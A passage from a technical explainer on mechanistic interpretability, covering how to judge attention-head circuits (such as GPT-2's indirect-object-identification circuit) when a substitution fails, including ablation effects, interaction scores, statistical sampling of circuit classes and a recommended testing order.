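The two families also differ in their training data and design, which could make their internal values less alike even if they used the same algorithm. A stronger test would include models from one family that use different algorithms for IOI, or models from different families that use the same one. The earlier test on hand-written algorithms partly addresses this, because the researchers knew which of those models should match. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, also had unexpectedly high scores that Sun and Toneva could not explain.

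They prove limits on what similar internal values can show. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the distance between two interpretations and $d$ is the distance between the models' internal values, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{L+1}.$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far each model's internal values are from a linear relationship with its output, $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the models' outputs, and $L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its internal values. A large enough $d$ therefore implies that the interpretations differ. A small $d$ gives a weaker guarantee that they match, because that guarantee also depends on how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. For a very abstract interpretation, such as "finds the right name", almost any working circuit is an implementation, so similar internal values guarantee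 little.

The level of detail also depends on which alterations the researcher makes. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that these alterations determine which interpretations the procedure compares. The procedure can indicate that two models probably use the same algorithm, but not what that algorithm is.

The method can also compare two tasks in one model. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of the next word with its labelling of parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 overall and significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar should matter most. Sun and Toneva did not compare two circuits for the same task in one model. That would require versions of each circuit that preserve its algorithm, and a way to check that any similarity comes from the circuits and not from their shared weights.

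## How to judge a circuit when one substitution fails

A researcher might replace one head in a working circuit with another that seems to do the same job, and find that the new circuit fails. The two heads may do different jobs, but the failure could also come from the rest of the circuit, the choice of prompts or the ablation. The failure doesn't show that the original circuit was wrong, or that it was the only right one, since a different replacement head might have worked.

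### Three claims

| Claim | After one failed substitution |
|---|---|
| This circuit is faithful | Still stands, if the original circuit passes the same test |
| These two heads are interchangeable in this circuit | Less likely, but not refuted |
| Every combination in the class is faithful | Refuted |

A circuit that reliably fails under the conditions that define a class of equivalent circuits is outside that class, whatever the reason. But whether two heads are interchangeable depends on what they do in the model, so a good substitute can still fail if the ablation is unsuitable or the measurement is noisy.

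Even if every swap of a single head succeeds, combinations of swaps may not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, remove head $i$ from a layer, multiply the output of another head $j$ in that layer by a number $\alpha$, and calculate how much of the damage this repairs on input $x$:

$$S_{i\to j}(x)=1-\frac{\min_\alpha D_{i\to j}(x;\alpha)}{D_i^{\mathrm{drop}}(x)}.$$

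Here $D_i^{\mathrm{drop}}$ is the change in the model's output after removing $i$, and $D_{i\to j}$ is the change that remains after turning $j$ up or down. A score of 1 means full repair. In an image recognition model with 12 heads in its last layer, the researchers ran every possible set of three, six or nine heads on 448 images. They conclude that scores for pairs don't reliably predict how well a whole set works, partly because several removed heads may depend on the same substitute. For example, a head C that can make up for losing either A or B may be unable to make up for losing both.

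### How much of the class has failed

In the nine-head example, heads a1, a2 and a3 are for job 1, b1 and b2 are for job 2, and c1 to c4 are for job 3. A circuit needs one head for job 1, one for job 2 and two for job 3, so there are 36 minimal circuits. The original circuit is {a1, b2, c1, c2}. A researcher replaces a1 with a3, and the new circuit, {a3, b2, c1, c2}, fails.

If a3 fails only beside b2, the class loses six circuits, one for each pair of heads that can do job 3, and 30 remain. If a3 fails beside both b1 and b2, the class loses all 12 circuits that contain a3, and 24 remain. Testing a3 with b1, in {a3, b1, c1, c2}, distinguishes these cases, provided the heads for job 3 aren't the problem. If a3 clashed with c1, this circuit would also fail, but the class would lose only the six circuits that contain both a3 and c1, leaving a different set of 30. Testing {a3, b1, c3, c4} would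 reveal that clash.

The class of 24 is as simple as the original one, because head a3 drops out of the role group for job 1 and the remaining choices still combine freely. In the class of 30, a3 cannot be combined with b2, and this exception creates a new blocking set. Removing a1, a2 and b1 leaves only a3 and b2 for jobs 1 and 2, so no circuit works. Someone who looked only at the role groups would expect a working circuit to remain.

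Head a3 may fail beside b2 because it needs something that only b1 provides, or because b2 disrupts it. Running a3 with both b1 and b2 distinguishes the two explanations. If the larger circuit works, a3 needs b1. If it fails, b2 is breaking a circuit that works without it, and methods that assume added heads are harmless will give wrong answers.

### Different jobs

The simplest explanation is that a3 doesn't do what a1 does. The control that removes a1 and adds nothing also helps test this. If the circuit with a3 scores no better than the control, a3 contributes nothing useful. If it scores worse, a3 is probably supplying misleading information.

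*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) shows that replacing attention heads with the wrong substitutes can do more damage than setting them to zero. It replaced heads with short programs that predict where a head attends. When each program came from a different functional category than the head it replaced, replacing only 5–10% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 1,000%. Programs written to match the heads could replace 30–40% of them without significantly reducing performance on other tasks.

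Similar heads are not necessarily good substitutes for each other. In image models, Chen, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well one head could replace another and how similar their weights, attention patterns or outputs were.

The AI safety company Conjecture proposed an early way to compare what heads represent, called an input swap graph. For every pair of prompts, the researcher runs the model on one prompt but gives the head the input it would have received on the other, then measures how much the model's predictions change. Prompts that can be swapped with little effect form groups, and what a group's prompts have in common suggests what the head's output represents. A set of 100 prompts requires about 10,000 runs.

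Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small grouped IOI prompts by the right answer, as expected. But head 9.7, which Wang and colleagues listed as a backup name mover, grouped them by the gender of the repeated name. Two heads from the published circuit's output stage can therefore represent different things, so exchanging them could fail.

Swap graphs can also mislead. If a component computes a sum but the output depends only on whether the sum is odd or even, inputs with different sums of the same parity will fall into the same group. A backup head has little effect on the answer in the intact model, so its graph there may be uninformative, and it might be better to remove the name movers first. Even if two heads produce the same groups, later components may be able to read only one head's output.

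*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used a stricter test on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, removing a small set of heads damaged arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then inserted that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but inserting the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head carried something about the prompt in general, not the instruction to add.

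No head that Quirke tested this way cleanly transferred a computation, although the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. The test may also miss some real transfers, since it found a transferable state for only one of three random starting points in a small model trained as a check. Still, the experiment shows why ablation is weak evidence that two heads do the same job. Both heads can matter, and restoring each can repair the damage from removing it, even if they contribute different things.

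### A missing partner, the wrong layer or a weak signal

A head can do the right job and still fail in a particular circuit. It may need a different partner, as in an AND gate. The test is to change the partner at the same time as the head. Comparing four scores then shows whether two heads clash. If $s$ is the circuit's logit difference, the interaction is

$$I=s(a3,b2)-s(a3,b1)-s(a1,b2)+s(a1,b1).$$

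Suppose the full model scores 3.56 and the tolerance is 15%, so a circuit must score at least 3.03. The table gives two possible sets of results for a3.

| | With b1 | With b2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3.50 | 3.20 | |
| a3, if it clashes with b2 | 3.40 | 1.00 | −2.10 |
| a3, if it is slightly weaker than a1 | 3.20 | 2.90 | 0 |

In both cases, a3 passes when paired with b1 and fails with b2, leaving 30 circuits. But a3 and b2 clash only if the interaction is large. If it is zero, each lowers the circuit's score by 0.30, and the combined loss puts the score just below the limit.

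*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how heads depend on each other. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the effects of removing each head alone, added up.

Combining noising and denoising can also help distinguish a missing partner from a weak signal. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues warn that if one test has a stricter threshold than the other, some inputs whose effects simply add will look like inputs to an AND or OR gate.

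If the substitute is in the wrong layer, the head that should use its output may already have run. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) describes a test that could check for this by copying a single head's weights into a position in another layer. If a3 works in a1's position, it performs the right computation but in the wrong layer of the original model. If it fails there, the result is ambiguous, because a3's weights were trained to read the residual stream at a different depth. Either way, the test can only diagnose the failed substitution, because the circuit is supposed to explain the original model and the test alters it.

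Garcia's main experiments compare two operations on whole layers. One overwrites a layer with a copy of another, so the original layer's computation is lost. The other exchanges the two layers, so both computations still happen but in a different order. In every pair tested, exchanging did no more damage than overwriting. If exchanging two components changes little, that therefore shows that their order hardly matters, which is weaker than showing that one can replace the other.

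The direction of a substitution matters too. For neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, overwriting in the more harmful direction typically changed the output about 1.5 times as much as overwriting in the other. Chen, Li and colleagues found that most pairs of heads in an image model were not strongly one-sided, but in about 4% of pairs, one head could repair more than a tenth of the damage from losing the other, with no repair in the opposite direction.

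A substitute may also be too weak. A researcher can test this by multiplying its output or by adding another head from the same role group. In one of Chen, Li and colleagues' image experiments, a fixed substitute repaired an average of 0.15% of the damage, or 22% when they chose the best multiplier for each image. Even with the best multiplier, the best single substitute in the same layer repaired an average of 21% of the damage in a language model about the size of GPT-2 small, and 44% in Qwen2.5-14B. Partial replacement therefore seems much more common than full replacement.

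These figures don't apply directly to circuit substitutions, because the experiment amplifies a head that is already active, while a substitution adds one that had been ablated. A circuit that works only with an amplified head also doesn't belong in the class, since the model never amplifies that head. If adding a second, unaltered head makes the circuit work, the larger circuit does belong, and the task needs more heads when a3 is one of them.

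### Effects of the ablation

Ablation can put a model into states it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across a wide range of methods. A head that works normally in the intact model could fail in a circuit because the values around it are unusual.

Whether a circuit works can depend solely on the reference values, which replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 attention heads and the later MLP blocks at the position where the model gives its answer, and replaced the output of every other head there with an average. When the averages came from ordinary text, the circuit's margin for the right answer fell below zero, compared with 1.13 nats in an intact model. A researcher who had swapped a head before running this test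 might have wrongly blamed the swap for the failure.

Miller and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of published circuits contains similar cases. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. It worked when everything outside it was replaced with average values, but its accuracy fell to zero when the replacements came from other prompts. The averages remove information about the sport, while values from another athlete's prompt push the model towards that athlete's sport. A somewhat weaker substitute could still produce the right answer when the information is missing, but not when the model is pushed towards a wrong one.

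Miller and colleagues also found that the published score for the IOI circuit depended on how many prompts went into the averages. Averages from about four prompts reproduced the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, and larger samples gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages from so few prompts are noisy enough to favour particular wrong names. They also tested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a tiny transformer, and its accuracy fell sharply when they kept its components only at the text positions the circuit specifies.

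A researcher can check the failure by repeating the test with another ablation, applying the same one to the original and new circuits. If the substitute passes one test and fails the other, the two results may still be close, with one score just above the limit and the other just below it. To tell whether they differ, the researcher has to compare the two effects directly, with their uncertainties.

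It may also help to check how far the internal values are from their normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting when such departures are harmful. It makes small edits to pretrained models, adding pathways that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts. Because the added pathways are known, the test can identify when an intervention has produced the right answer through one of them. A substitution that succeeds may likewise rely on a pathway the intact model doesn't use.

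The strictest test, by Hadad and colleagues, covers a range of values. Across four image datasets, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed it. It is unfair to require the substitute to pass such a test if the original circuit would fail it.

### Failures on some prompts and failures by a small margin

An average can hide a failure that affects only some prompts. Garcia found that replacing either of two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium with a copy of the other changed the output by 0.036 nats on average, but by 0.25 nats on the worst prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues looked for the best of five substitutes for each head in an image model, on each of 32 images. The substitute that was most often best for a head was best on only 31% of the images, and the best substitute was the same for two different images about as often as it would be if chosen at random.

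For IOI, a researcher should at least check ABBA and BABA prompts separately, then sentence templates and names. If a3 failed beside b2 only on BABA prompts, the class for ABBA prompts would still have 36 circuits, while the class for both orders would have 30. Restricting the task to ABBA would restore the six lost circuits, but a circuit could then succeed by always choosing the first name. The researcher would have to state the narrower task and test it on new prompts.

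If the substitute falls just outside the tolerance, the tolerance may be too tight for a measurement as noisy as faithfulness. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit's faithfulness can vary sharply from prompt to prompt. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the circuit's logit difference was more than 100 times the model's. This can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

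The method of averaging can determine whether the substitute passes. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%.

Testing many circuits also produces false failures. If a test wrongly fails a good circuit 5% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure among 36 good circuits is 84%. A researcher should therefore repeat a failed test on new prompts before removing a circuit from the class.

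Some failures depend on whether the goal is to perform well or to match the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure these separately. Both measures start from

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. One measure rewards a high $f$, while the other penalises any distance from 1. If the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model 3.56, a circuit that scores 3.10 has an $f$ of 0.87, and a substitute that raises the score to 4.50 has an $f$ of 1.26. The substitute improves performance but matches the model less well.

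MIB calculates both measures for circuits of ten sizes, so the results don't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. It also fixes which altered prompt goes with each original, and its private IOI test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. These rules make scores from different search methods easier to compare, though MIB was not designed to test whether heads are interchangeable.

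### When the original circuit was never faithful

A failed substitution means little if the original circuit fails the same test. This may happen often with automated searches. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* lists seven circuits that EAP found for different versions of the IOI task in GPT-2 small, each with 5% of the model's edges. Their faithfulness on the prompts used to find them ranged from −0.85 to 0.40, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

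Published circuits found by hand can also fall short. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six of them through three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
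- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

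The IOI and later-year circuits failed, but they were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. If a head's connections are among those removable edges, almost any substitute will seem to work.

The equivalence test can be adapted to compare an original circuit with a substitute, but it measures only which one scores higher, not by how much. A substitute that was always slightly worse would therefore fail, while one that was slightly better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest would pass. The test works best alongside a limit on the size of the difference.

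Shi and colleagues also found that when they replaced values with those from a similar prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge it.

More recent work tries to guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular prompts. After repeating a search on random subsets of the data, *Certified Circuits* includes components that are almost always selected, excludes those that almost never are, and makes no decision about the rest. If $\tau$ is the required share of votes and $p$ the probability of deleting each example, each decision holds for up to

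$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the data. With $\tau=0.8$ and $p=0.9$, for example, $r$ is 3. The guarantee has a stated level of confidence, because the vote comes from a limited number of searches. On language tasks that included IOI, this method gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and the same or better accuracy.

This method could fail when heads are interchangeable. If half the searches select a1 and the other half select a3, neither head gets enough votes, and the final circuit may have no head for job 1. The list of undecided components would then be a good place to look for substitutes.

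### Classes too large to test

A researcher can test every member of a class of 36 circuits. For a larger class, they can test a random sample to bound the share that fails. If a share $p$ of the class fails, the chance that $n$ random members all pass is $(1-p)^n$. When all $n$ pass, setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failing share that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

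| Random members tested, no failures | Upper limit on the failing share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of 30 sampled members fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 15%, and the claim that every member works is false. A sample with no failures can't prove that claim, but it supports the weaker claim that most members work.

Suppose a behaviour has ten jobs, and a circuit needs one of three heads for each job. The class has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, members. If two heads from different jobs fail when used together, one circuit in 9 contains both, and a sample of 30 circuits has only a 3% chance of including none of them. If the failure requires a particular combination of three heads from different jobs, it affects one circuit in 27, and the chance that the sample includes none rises to 32%.

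The limits apply only if every member is equally likely to be chosen. When the jobs are independent, the researcher can meet this condition by choosing the heads for each job at random. Changing one head at a time in the original circuit does not meet it, because that leaves out most combinations. The result also applies only to the prompts and ablation used in the test.

Shi and colleagues use the same statistics to test whether a circuit is better than chance. They draw 100 random circuits and test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, the proposed circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

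### Trimming the class to fit the results

A sceptic could object that no failure ever counts against a class, because a researcher can always remove the circuits that failed and call the rest the class. For example, removing the six circuits with a3 and b2 leaves 30 members, all of which pass.

This is a fair criticism of any class defined after the results are known. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the class's members before testing, which means writing down the role groups, the number of heads each job needs, and the test conditions. "Thirty of 36 passed, and every failure combined a3 with b2" is then a real finding, because more circuits could have failed, or the failures could have had nothing in common.

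The researcher may still narrow the class, but the smaller class is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. If {a3, b2, c1, c2} has failed and {a3, b1, c1, c2} has passed, the rule that a3 doesn't work beside b2 predicts that the five untested circuits with a3 and b2 will fail and the five untested circuits with a3 and b1 will pass. A rule with one exception is informative about the model if its predictions are correct, but a class that needs a separate exception for every failure only lists the test results.

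The same discipline applies to controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns between two versions of a model to find the layers responsible for a bias. For one run, it specified in advance that two controls should score below 0.3, and one of them reached 0.47. Reporting the miss lets readers judge how specific the main effect is. In some experiments, Quirke also set conditions that a run had to meet to count as evidence either way. These conditions must be fixed in advance too, or a researcher could declare any unwelcome failure invalid.

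### An order for the tests

The checks that could make the whole experiment meaningless should come first:

1. Write down the behaviour, prompts, ablation, measure, tolerance and members of the class. Set some prompts aside.
2. Run the original circuit on prompts that played no part in finding it. If it fails, stop.
3. Remove the head and add nothing. If the circuit still passes, it doesn't need the head, and a substitution will show nothing.
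4. Add the substitute with the connections specified in advance. If the circuit fails, repeat the test on new prompts.
5. Compare scores for different types of prompt, and see how close the failure is to the limit.
6. Run the original and the substitute under a second ablation, and compare the two effects directly.
7. Change the other heads one job at a time to find out which combinations fail.
8. Try a stronger signal, an extra head from the same group, or a copy of the substitute in the original head's position.
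9. If none of this explains the failure, compare what the two heads represent, using swaps between prompts with matched controls.
10. Test the rest of the class, or a random sample of it. If the results lead to a smaller class, test that on the prompts set aside in step 1.

Anyone reporting a circuit should state which of the three claims they are making and describe the conditions from step 1 in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The conditions matter because Méloux and colleagues found that changing two settings of a search can produce an almost entirely different circuit.

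The researcher should also report the scores of the full model, the original circuit, the circuit with a gap, and each substitute, and how much each score varies across prompts. They should list both failures and successes, and state whether they chose the members before or after seeing the results. For the nine-head example, the main result could be this short: "The circuit {a1, b2, c1, c2} is faithful to within 15% on new prompts. Of the 36 circuits specified in advance, 30 passed. All six failures combined a3 with b2, and they failed again under a second ablation."
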